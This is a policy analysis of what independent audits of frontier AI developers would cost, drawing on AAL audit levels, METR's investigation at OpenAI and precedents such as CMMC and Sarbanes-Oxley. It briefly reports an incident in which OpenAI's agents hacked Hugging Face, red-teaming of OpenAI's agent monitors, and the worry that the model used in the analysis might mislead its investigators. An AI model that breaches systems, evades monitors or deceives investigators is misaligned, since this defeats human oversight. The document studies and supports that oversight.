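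A common mistake is to omit the baseline, which is what firms would have spent anyway. Suppose four of the six developers in the audit example had already hired auditors under the White House accord, and the same work satisfied Illinois. The Illinois rule would then add $4 million in costs, not $12 million. California's economists tried to allow for existing practice in the automated-decision estimate, but they based the adjustment on "our own understanding of the regulatory delta" (the difference between the new rules and the old ones), so outsiders can't check it.

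Forecasts also tend to describe an average firm. California assigned 120 hours to every business that would need a risk assessment, whatever its size. Some of the errors may cancel out across tens of thousands of businesses, but they may not across six developers. An average also doesn't show how the burden differs between firms. A $2 million audit takes 0.4 per cent of annual revenue from a firm with revenue of $500 million, and 0.004 per cent from one with $50 billion.

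Official forecasts usually leave out the cost of delay because the formula has no input for it. If each of the six developers spent $10 billion a year on research and preparing for the audit slowed that research by 0.1 per cent, the loss would be $60 million, five times the $12 million for staff and fees. A forecast could therefore omit most of the cost even if all its figures were correct.

Finally, forecasts often come from people with a stake in the result. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which appeared on the website of the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of SB 1047, concluded that the bill would cause substantial parts of California's AI industry to close or leave the state. The losses it lists include 111,259 jobs in an industry category that covers most research in engineering and the physical and life sciences, not just AI. It never estimates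 what a developer would spend on compliance, so it cannot show that the cost would be high enough to make anyone leave. It also describes a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 per cent, when it is 132 per cent.

Supporters of a rule have interests too. A department that will receive new staff has reason to ask for enough of them, and a bill's sponsor wants the total to look small. Developers can support or oppose a rule. Anthropic supported SB 813, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed it as premature. A company that already pays outside assessors loses little when a law makes its rivals do the same, so a low estimate from such a company needs as much checking as a high one from an opponent.

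## Records of outside assessments: time, staff and computing

Officials who forecast the cost of an audit have to guess how long it will take. Only a few outside assessors have published how many people they sent to a developer, how long the work took and, in one case, how much computing it used. These records are a better basis for estimating an audit's price than wage statistics, but most concern how models behave rather than how well a developer protects the weights.

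### What an assessment uses

An assessor's staff are expensive because they need much the same skills as the people whose work they check. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands.

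One public budget gives a rough idea of what audit staff cost. AVERI, an AI auditing institute led by Brundage, was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The article doesn't give the period the money would cover. If it lasts two years, each employee costs about $464,000 a year, or about $2,100 a day over 220 working days. A commercial firm would add a profit margin, so the calculations below use $2,500 a day.

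Assessors also need computing. They run the model on thousands of test tasks, and they increasingly use AI to read the results.

Secure access adds a smaller cost. The developer may issue monitored laptops, set aside a room on its premises or limit the most sensitive material to a few members of the team. Software could eventually replace some of this. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system from the non-profit OpenMined that runs tests inside protected NVIDIA H100 chips, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. They tried it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

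The developer's staff have to explain how things work. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Staff also have to collect the data the assessors ask for and check the report for secrets before publication.

### Four levels of audit

One assessment can cost much more than another because it goes much deeper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed the four AI Assurance Levels to describe that depth. The paper's co-authors include staff of several organisations that assess AI models and would gain work if governments adopted the scale.

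| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Readiness, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with some safeguards off; a few internal documents | Achievable; early pilots complete | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; test logs, security documents and past decisions; staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
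| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027, with large investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and sites without notice | Possibly late 2027, with large investment | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and can find only glaring problems. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. That can expose careless work or a gap between policy and practice, but the auditor still assumes that the company isn't deliberately hiding anything. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to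 checking compliance with an arms treaty.

The paper describes its costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty, and shows no calculation. It also gives one figure for AAL-3 and AAL-4 together, although AAL-4 would probably cost much more because it requires several independent teams and the destruction of some hardware samples to look for tampering.

Illinois's yearly audit looks closest to AAL-2. An auditor who mostly accepts the company's word can't properly judge its compliance or internal controls, and the Act's access terms are broad enough for an AAL-2 audit. The $1 million fee assumed earlier for Illinois is therefore at the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues suggest.

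### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The fullest record concerns the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the AI agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises, questioned nine of its researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 of API credits. OpenAI supplied these credits, which pay for requests to its models, for free. METR took no fee, as is its standard policy.

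The team planned to stay for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited it back twice in August. The first return visit was to clarify how the company had put the data together. The second was to study a fuller set of transcripts, the records of each agent's actions and reasoning, which had grown from about 285 to about 1,300. METR published its 91-page report on 26 August, four weeks after the first visit began. An assessor who had agreed a fixed price for the original plan would have spent three times as long on site for the same fee.

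The computing bill was so large because the team used AI to read the transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens each. Suppose they averaged only one million. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for each one:

1,300 transcripts × 50 hours = 65,000 hours

The reading would cost about $20 million at $2,500 per eight-hour day. AI agents did much of it for about a fiftieth of that, but Wijk and colleagues found them much less reliable than human researchers and had trouble checking their work. The main model used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the incident, and they concede they would have struggled to notice if it had misled them.

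Three people worked on site for six days, a total of 18 person-days. The computing cost about $22,000 per person-day, nearly nine times the assumed day rate. Even if all three worked full-time for the four weeks, their time would be worth about $150,000, less than half the computing bill.

The $400,000 is presumably what a customer would have paid for the same credits. Running the model probably cost OpenAI less, unless it had to turn away paying customers to free the capacity. OpenAI did have to reserve a lot of capacity, because it raised the team's limit, at the team's request, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

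Wijk and colleagues do not report how many hours OpenAI's staff spent. Apart from the interviews, employees had to assemble several datasets and review a long report for trade secrets. If that took 400 hours, it would have cost about $100,000 at the $250 hourly rate used in the Illinois example.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the models and their behaviour, and excluded the extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The assessment therefore didn't examine whether a thief could have taken the weights, though it provides the best evidence on the time, staff and computing an outside assessment takes.

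### What assessors have done since January

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside assessors often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests reach AAL-1 at best. Assessors have since gained much deeper access at two companies.

One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They found several new vulnerabilities and wrote a 61-page internal report.

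In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic provides equipment and workspace for the team's six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, though Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

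| Assessment | Assessors | Time | Developer's staff interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, OpenAI | 3 | 6 days on site, report after four weeks | 9 |
| Monitoring of internal agents, OpenAI | 2 | 3 weeks | About 12 |
| METR team inside Anthropic | 6 | Began by October 2026 | No figure yet |

Both assessments at OpenAI had more access than AAL-1 requires, but they were too short and too narrow for AAL-2, which calls for months of work on the company's wider practices. The team at Anthropic could reach AAL-2 if it stays long enough and looks beyond the models. Its access may be close to what AAL-3 requires.

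Methods have developed more slowly than access. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 only if someone invested in standard methods and in ways to protect company secrets. In September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting company Accenture would also place evaluators at Anthropic, and wrote that there were still no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both call it an AAL-2 audit.

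AAL-3, one of the higher levels, requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, but Anthropic pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. Together that is at least $400 million a year, far more than a single audit would cost. Six full-time evaluators at $2,500 a day each cost $3.3 million a year, which is consistent with the estimate of several million dollars for AAL-3. The planned investment would pay for about 120 such teams, so much of it will presumably go towards training, tools and work for other clients.

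These cases are a small and unusual sample. METR staff took part in all three assessments in the table, and both developers invited them. A company that refuses outside assessors produces no record. METR doesn't charge for this work, so the best-documented case doesn't show the market price of staff time.

Good relations between OpenAI and its assessors probably kept the work short. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's researchers for their openness. They also say they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting assessors in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A developer that accepts an auditor only because the law requires one may answer more slowly and dispute more requests.

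### The price of an AAL-1 and an AAL-2 audit

The records are detailed enough to estimate roughly what an audit costs. In the example below, an AAL-1 audit covers one system, while an AAL-2 audit covers several systems as well as the company's security and decision-making.

| Item | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors and time | 4 people for 6 weeks | 6 people for 16 weeks |
| Working days | 120 | 480 |
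| Fee for their time, at $2,500 a day | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Computing | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Secure access: laptops, rooms, legal agreements | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer's staff, at $250 an hour | $100,000 (400 hours) | $1,000,000 (4,000 hours) |
| **Total** | **$520,000** | **$2,700,000** |
| Fee as a share of the total | 58% | 44% |

The AAL-2 computing figure matches METR's bill, and the 4,000 hours match the Illinois example. The team sizes, durations and other amounts are assumptions. Excluding the developer's own staff, the totals are $420,000 and $1.7 million. These are consistent with the estimates by Brundage and colleagues, but this is only mild support because those estimates are rough too.

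The fee is more than half the cost at AAL-1 but less than half at AAL-2. Most of the change comes from the developer's own staff. An assessor's day costs as much as ten hours of an employee's time:

$2,500 ÷ $250 = 10 hours

If each day of an assessor's work takes more than ten hours of the developer's staff time, the developer spends more on its own staff than on the assessor's fee. The AAL-1 example needs about 3 hours per assessor day and the AAL-2 example about 8. A developer with poor records could easily exceed ten, because its staff would have to reconstruct decisions that nobody wrote down. In the high case of the Illinois example, the developer's staff would work 16,000 hours at a cost of $4 million, more than three times the fee.

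Computing can also cost more than the auditors' fee. The AAL-2 example allows about $830 of computing per assessor day, while METR's team used about $22,000 for each day on site. At METR's rate, computing for a tenth of the auditors' 480 days would cost about $1.1 million, nearly as much as their fee. The cost depends heavily on whether auditors have to read through the records of AI agents or mostly examine documents and interview people. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but say auditors may spend the savings on more computing as the risks grow.

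Security rules for the audit add to the fee. If the on-site restrictions that Illinois allows cut the auditors' output by a fifth, the same AAL-2 audit would take 600 days instead of 480 and cost $300,000 more.

Even the AAL-2 total is small next to the $10 million that a 0.1 per cent slowdown would cost a developer with a $10 billion research budget. Such a company should probably care less about the auditor's day rate than about how often the audit interrupts its researchers. A more expensive auditor who knows what to ask for could save it money by interrupting them less.

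### Testing models and auditing weight security

The AAL-2 example combines a security review with an assessment of model behaviour, and the two jobs need different people. OpenAI gave them to different organisations after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike among the advisers who checked OpenAI's key findings and helped identify security improvements, while METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. Neither CrowdStrike's fee and hours nor the price of any outside review of weight protection at a frontier developer appears to be public.

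An audit of weight security examines whether someone could copy the files. The auditors check who has access, read the logs, inspect the devices that store the decryption keys and confirm that the limits on outgoing data work. They can also hire penetration testers, specialists who try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Companies already let such testers see sensitive information under strict terms, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so developers don't have to invent the legal and practical arrangements. Testers also don't need to run the model much, so computing costs stay low.

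The price of an outside assessment depends on which attacker the assessors imitate. RAND's security levels define the size of each attack, and the table shows the price of imitating it in full at the $2,500 day rate.

| Attack imitated | Testers and time | Working days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 1 person for 4 weeks | 20 | $50,000 |
| SL3 | 10 people for 3 months | 600 | $1.5 million |
| SL4 | 100 people for a year | 22,000 | $55 million |

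The SL4 figure is more than five times the attacker's budget on RAND's scale, which allows $100,000 per person. Developers are unlikely to buy such a test every year.

A developer can save most of the cost of a security test by giving the testers its network plans and an ordinary employee's login. A real attacker may spend months learning how a network fits together, but testers with this access can spend all their time on the defences around the weights. Four testers working for four weeks would cost $200,000. The result would then apply only to the parts they tried, so the auditor rather than the developer should choose those parts.

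Penetration testing is less useful for assessing defenses against some of the methods that intelligence services use. A team that attacks over the network won't discover that a supplier has altered a chip or that a wall leaks radio signals. Checking for those problems requires hardware laboratories and building inspectors, which would make an audit at SL4 or SL5 considerably more expensive. An auditor at those levels would also have to rely more on reviewing the design, because no affordable test can match an intelligence service's capabilities.

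Good results in one area of security don't make up for poor results in another. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well but leave its stored weights exposed.

Security reviews and model tests also recur at different rates. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep security review once or twice a year, since security changes fairly slowly, but a new model release can make earlier test results out of date. A developer that released four major models in a year and bought an AAL-1 audit for each would spend about $2.1 million.

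A yearly audit limited to weight security could cost much less than the AAL-2 example. For a developer aiming at SL3, it might include the $200,000 penetration test, a six-week review of the controls by four auditors costing $300,000, and 1,000 hours of the developer's staff time costing $250,000. The total would be $750,000, a little over a quarter of the AAL-2 figure. Replacing the short penetration test with a full imitation of an SL3 attack would raise the total to about $2 million.

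## Costs of comparable regimes in other industries

The $750,000 estimate for a yearly audit of weight security depends on assumed team sizes and hours. Other industries have longer records of what outside checks cost. American defence contractors, cloud providers and listed companies all pay for such checks on their controls. The rules for listed companies are old enough that the regulator's cost forecast can be compared with what companies later spent.

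### RAND's comparison of security regimes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looks for lessons in American rules that make private organisations protect dangerous sites or sensitive data. The RAND team chose regimes that differ in who runs them, what they protect and whether firms can opt out. They count seven, including the rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards, but one of their lists adds an eighth, the federal programme for cloud services. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

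Every regime had four elements to some degree, and firms' security had more gaps where one of the four was weak:

- **Leadership and capacity.** Someone needs the authority, staff and expertise to run the regime. The office that enforces HIPAA, the health-privacy law, lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023. At one point it had 60 of them for more than a million organisations.
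- **Security requirements.** Firms need to know what to protect and how well. The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites for more than a decade, and some sites no longer found it relevant.
- **Verification.** Someone has to check. The Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for themselves, but when auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found weak handling of known software flaws and missing login protections.
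- **Enforcement.** Firms must lose something if they fail. The electricity industry's own standards body had no legal power over utilities until Congress granted it in 2005, and some had not fully followed its rules.

Mitch and colleagues then rate four ways of governing AI security.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
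| Authorisation for firms that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements, and the study puts no dollar amounts on the burden. It also couldn't establish which of the existing regimes produced the best security, because little information about firms' security performance is public.

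Illinois's law combines the first and last approaches by requiring a yearly audit but letting each developer set its own level of security. That may make the auditor's job harder. Mitch and colleagues found that flexible rules take more work to oversee than fixed ones, because the assessor has to judge each firm's plan separately instead of using a common checklist.

### Certification of defence contractors

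The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how cheap an assessment can be when the list of requirements is fixed. Through it, the US Department of Defense checks whether contractors protect the sensitive but unclassified information it shares with them. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and firms assess themselves every year. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and most firms at that level need an assessment by a private assessor every three years and must confirm each year that they still comply. Level 3 adds 24 more requirements, according to JD Supra's *Ready or Not, CMMC Is Here*, and government staff do the assessment.

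The table gives the forecasts in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

| Forecast cost per firm | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2 outside assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Assessor's fee within the Level 2 figure | $31,234 | $52,056 |
| Level 3 engineering, once | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
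| Level 3 engineering, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |
| Level 3 assessment, over three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |

A Level 2 assessment costs about the same for small and large firms. At Level 1, the estimated cost is higher for small firms, because the Department assumes that they hire a consultant for work that a larger firm's own staff can do. A contractor with $5 million in revenue would spend about 2 per cent of a year's revenue on each three-year Level 2 cycle, compared with about 0.002 per cent for a contractor with $5 billion.

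The assessor's fee is 44 per cent of the larger firm's Level 2 cost, the same share as in the AAL-2 example for AI developers. But the contractor's assessment takes only 25 working days, with five assessors spending a week each, compared with 480 in the AAL-2 example. In its figures, the Department assumes that the firm has one computer system to assess and passes at the first attempt.

The US Department of Defense's cost estimates for CMMC Level 2 include proving that 110 security measures are in place but not implementing them, because defence contracts have required the measures since the end of 2017. This is a correct use of incremental cost, but audits in 2019 showed that some contractors had never done the work. Those firms must now pay for the overdue security as well as the assessment, and they will probably attribute the whole cost to CMMC.

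For Level 3, the forecast also includes the cost of meeting the requirements, because they are new. Over three years, a larger firm would spend about $33.5 million on engineering and about $162,000, or half a per cent as much, on its Level 2 and Level 3 assessments combined. The true percentage is somewhat higher because taxpayers cover the government assessors' time, but meeting the requirements still costs far more than assessing compliance.

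All of these figures are official forecasts. The Department raised some of them after firms commented on an earlier version of the programme, partly to allow for outside consultants and more preparation time. Contracts began to include the certification requirement only in November 2025, and the Department is phasing it in over three years, so it's too early to compare its forecasts with a full cycle of real assessments.

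### Authorisation of cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has run for much longer, but its costs are harder to determine. A company that wants to sell a cloud service to federal agencies has to meet security controls, which are stricter where a breach would do more damage. An independent assessor tests the service and an agency authorises it. The provider then has to keep scanning for weaknesses and pass a new assessment every year.

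The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that estimates of what FedRAMP costs vary widely and that actual costs are unclear. The estimates ran from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*, partly because agencies and providers included different things. The White House budget office had never told agencies which costs to track. Dave Hinchman of the GAO told Federal News Network that most of the numbers were reconstructed afterward by people trying to separate FedRAMP from their other spending.

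That range is too wide to show how cost varies with a provider's size, and it gives no outcome to compare with a forecast. It does suggest why two providers can honestly report such different costs for complying with the same rule. Some providers told the GAO that they had to update their infrastructure to meet federal requirements. A provider that counts this work includes the cost of the updates in its total, while one that was already secure reports little more than the assessor's fee.

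The budget office wants to make FedRAMP cheaper, but it can't tell whether it has succeeded without consistent cost records. Illinois could avoid this problem if developers kept separate records of staff hours, fees, computing and new security work, starting with the first audit in 2028. Estimates reconstructed five years later would probably again range from thousands to millions of dollars.

FedRAMP has also had problems that make an assessment more expensive than its quoted price. Providers complained to the GAO that assessors were inconsistent and that they struggled to find an agency willing to sponsor them. Mitch and colleagues add that slow approvals led some agencies to use services that had no authorisation. Equally slow reviews of frontier models would delay their release.

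### Audits of financial controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the best-known case of an audit rule that cost more than expected. Congress passed the Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's managers to report each year on whether its financial controls work. Financial controls are the procedures that keep the accounts accurate, such as limits on who can approve a payment. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to give its own opinion on the controls, though many smaller companies are now exempt.

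#### The forecasts and the first year

In June 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that managers' work under section 404(a) would cost about $91,000 per company per year, excluding the auditor's fee, but conceded that it had limited data. It expected many companies to spend more than this in the first year and less in later ones (SEC, 2003).

Companies' own forecasts were also too low. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* gives the averages from surveys by Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance staff.

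| Cost per company, first year | Forecast in January 2004 | Forecast in July 2004 | Reported in March 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | $613,250 | $1,283,385 | $1,337,935 |
| Outside costs other than the auditor | $732,100 | $1,037,100 | $1,716,987 |
| Auditor's fee for section 404(b) | $590,100 | $823,200 | $1,301,050 |
| **Total** | **$1,935,450** | **$3,143,685** | **$4,355,972** |

The reported total was 2.25 times the January forecast. The time companies' own staff spent was only 4 per cent above the July forecast, but auditors' fees were 58 per cent above it and other outside costs 66 per cent. One likely reason is that thousands of companies were looking for the same consultants and auditors at once, which no company could see from its own plans.

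The 48-fold difference between FEI's $4.36 million and the SEC's $91,000 is not a fair measure of the regulator's error. The FEI figure includes the auditor's fees, and the 217 companies in the survey had average revenues of $5 billion, according to Euromoney. The SEC's average covered every company that files yearly reports, including many tiny ones.

A later survey by the regulator's staff, SEC (2009), allows a fairer test of the $91,000 forecast because it separates out companies that had to comply only with section 404(a), the part the forecast covered. Their mean cost was $425,000 in the year before a set of reforms in 2007 and $336,000 in the year after. The medians were $111,000 and $162,000. The typical company therefore spent between 1.2 and 1.8 times the forecast, while a minority with very high costs pulled the mean up to about four times the forecast. The forecast's true error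 was probably larger, because these were mostly small companies and the forecast was an average for all sizes.

#### How the cost settled

Costs fell quickly once companies had been through the process. The average in FEI's survey was $1.7 million for 2007, 61 per cent below the first year. The companies surveyed may have differed from year to year, so the true fall could be larger or smaller.

The SEC's survey found a smaller decline among companies that need the auditor's opinion. Their mean cost fell from $2.87 million before the 2007 reforms to $2.33 million after them, and they expected to pay $2.03 million the following year, a total fall of 29 per cent. In the reforms, the SEC gave managers clearer guidance and approved a new auditing standard that dropped unnecessary procedures.

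Experience and better rules both seem to have lowered costs. Companies with more years of experience had lower costs relative to their assets. Companies in their second year also paid significantly less after the reforms than second-year companies had paid before them, which experience alone can't explain. The survey found no clear saving for companies in their first year, so the start-up cost was hard to avoid even with a better standard.

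GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) followed 98 companies as they lost their exemption from section 404(b). Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, as some companies paid their auditors for a trial run, and they rose by only $47,000 the year after. The sample is small and does not represent all listed companies, but these increases give a rough price for adding an auditor's opinion on controls in a mature market, with an established standard and an auditor who already knows the client.

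Costs can rise again even if the rules don't change. One member of a company's audit committee told the GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the body that supervises auditors for demanding more. Officials there said that the standard had been the same since 2007 and that they had not changed how they applied it. The GAO's own sample showed little change in fees between 2019 and 2023, so this company may be unusual.

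#### Large and small companies

Larger companies pay more to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley, but much less as a share of revenue. In the law's early years, companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to GAO figures in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. A 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, cited by the GAO, found the same pattern. Companies with revenues between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance work, while those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million.

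This imbalance has led to repeated exemptions. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from section 404(b), and in 2012 it exempted many young companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much broader exemption. The plan, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026), would raise the threshold for the SEC's largest category of company from $700 million to $2 billion and give newly listed companies five years before they can enter it. Only companies in that category would need the auditor's opinion. Their share of all companies filing yearly reports would fall from 35 to 19 per cent, according to Schneider Downs, an accounting firm.

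The SEC's plan would reduce auditors' scrutiny of a relatively small part of the market. The companies affected account for 6.5 per cent of the value of publicly held shares, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). Frontier AI laws began with a similar compromise. Illinois requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Exempting smaller companies is harder to justify for model weights, because a small developer's stolen model could do as much harm as a large developer's, whereas a small company's false accounts mostly hurt its own investors.

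### Audits of large online platforms

The firms covered by the audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act look more like frontier developers. The rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so few qualify, and most of those belong to rich companies. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of how it meets its duties under the Act, which include dealing with illegal content and reducing the risks its service creates for society. Those duties are broad and fairly new, as a frontier developer's are.

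This would be a valuable precedent if the prices were public. Platforms have to publish their audit reports, but the Act doesn't require them to include the fee. The reports therefore can't show what an audit costs, how the cost varies between platforms or whether any forecast was right. Illinois's rule that developers publish a redacted audit report could also leave audit fees undisclosed.

### Where frontier developers differ

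#### Attackers backed by states

Financial auditors look for error and fraud, and most of the other regimes deal mainly with accidents or ordinary crime. CMMC Level 3 is the closest comparison to protecting weights, because NIST wrote its extra requirements to counter skilled, persistent attackers. But its engineering cost of $21.1 million is less than a tenth of the $270 million estimated for shielding one 100-megawatt data centre. Level 3 contractors protect unclassified documents on office networks, while a developer aiming for SL5 has to protect a working data centre.

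These precedents are therefore more useful for estimating the cost of auditing than the cost of securing model weights. A developer that used CMMC costs to budget for SL4 or SL5 would set aside far too little.

#### Standards that have not settled

Sarbanes-Oxley had the advantage of an established profession that already audited the same companies every year, but its costs fell only after several years and a second auditing standard. FedRAMP's assessors work from a written set of controls, but providers still found the assessors inconsistent. Illinois's auditors will have no named standard and little experience with this kind of audit.

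The FEI surveys give a way to allow for this. The earlier forecast for an Illinois audit was $2 million a year per developer, half for staff and half for the fee. If it is wrong by the same factor as the companies' forecasts of January 2004, then:

$2 million × 2.25 = $4.5 million

Six developers would pay $27 million in the first year instead of $12 million. The multiplier comes from a single case, so it's better for testing a budget than for predicting costs. The White House accord might reduce the first-year increase, because six companies and their auditors will have had a year of practice before Illinois's requirement starts.

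#### Systems that keep changing

Complying with Sarbanes-Oxley became cheaper partly because the work repeats. A company pays its suppliers in much the same way each year, so last year's tests and documents remain useful. A CMMC assessment is valid for three years on similar reasoning. But a frontier developer may change its models, chips and networks within months, so earlier work may be less useful. This happens on a smaller scale under Sarbanes-Oxley. According to the GAO's report, when a company brings in new technology, its auditor has to test it in the first year, which raises the cost.

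A simple model treats whatever has changed as if the developer were in its first year again:

yearly cost = settled cost × share unchanged + first-year cost × share changed

Suppose the first audit costs $4.5 million and the cost would settle at about $1.8 million if nothing changed, a fall as large as the one in FEI's surveys. A developer that replaces half of its audited systems each year would keep paying a little over $3 million, so it would get only about half of the saving that listed companies did.

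#### Only a few firms

The Department of Defense expects about 118,000 companies to need outside assessments at CMMC Level 2, according to JD Supra. Assessors can spread the cost of training, software and test methods across all of them. If those fixed costs came to $30 million, each contractor's share would be about $250, compared with $5 million each if six frontier developers had to cover the same amount. Fixed costs could therefore add more to the price of AI audits than the auditors' time, unless governments or charities pay for some of the methods.

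A small number of firms is easier to supervise, though. HIPAA's enforcers could visit only a tiny fraction of the organisations they oversaw, so they relied on complaints, breach reports and random checks. A regulator overseeing six developers could know each one well and settle disputes about the rules before an audit began. That should save both sides time, if the regulator can hire people who understand the technology.

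#### Money, pay and scope

Frontier developers can afford these audits more easily than most firms in the precedents. The companies in FEI's survey spent about 0.09 per cent of revenue on section 404 compliance in the first year. A $4.5 million audit would cost a developer with revenue of $5 billion the same share, but would cost one just above Illinois's threshold 0.9 per cent. That higher share is closer to the burden on small listed companies, whose complaints led to the exemptions.

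Higher pay, by contrast, raises the cost for AI developers. The Department of Defense prices a contractor's own staff at $36 to $191 an hour, depending on seniority, while the estimates for AI developers use $250 an hour for everyone. At these rates, the same number of hours would cost a developer at least 30 per cent more than they would cost a contractor, even if the contractor used only its most senior staff.

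Limiting the scope of the controls and the audit would help to keep costs down. Financial controls apply to every office that sells, buys or pays wages. In Protiviti's survey, companies with a single location spent about $700,000 on internal compliance work, and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million. A developer could give its auditor less to inspect by keeping its model weights in a few places, but it would lose much of that advantage if it served its models from dozens of data centres run by several cloud companies.

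Developers also start with more security than many of the contractors did. Anthropic already maintains more than 100 controls for its ASL-3 standard, about as many as the 110 requirements at CMMC Level 2. If Illinois's auditors found those controls working and well documented, the audit would add little expense beyond the fee and staff time. Anthropic would have to pay to close any gaps like those found in 2019, although much of that spending would fulfil promises it had made before the audit.

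## Whether there are enough qualified assessors

The audit prices estimated so far assume that a developer can find an available assessor. The six signatories of the White House accord must each hire one by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Six developers need only dozens of auditors, but the best-known specialists are already busy, and no government appears to have approved any assessors to do these audits.

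### Who can do the work now

Specialist evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research know the most about how frontier models behave, but they are small. METR sent two employees to OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry and has six people at Anthropic, and AVERI was raising money for a staff of 14. Their published work is mostly about models and AI agents, so they would probably need help to inspect a building, a supply chain or a key store.

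Security testing firms have more people who can break into a network or review who has access to it. CrowdStrike, which advised OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, is one example. These firms may lack experience with AI clusters, which have weak points that ordinary offices don't, such as saved training checkpoints and traffic between chips that nobody can inspect.

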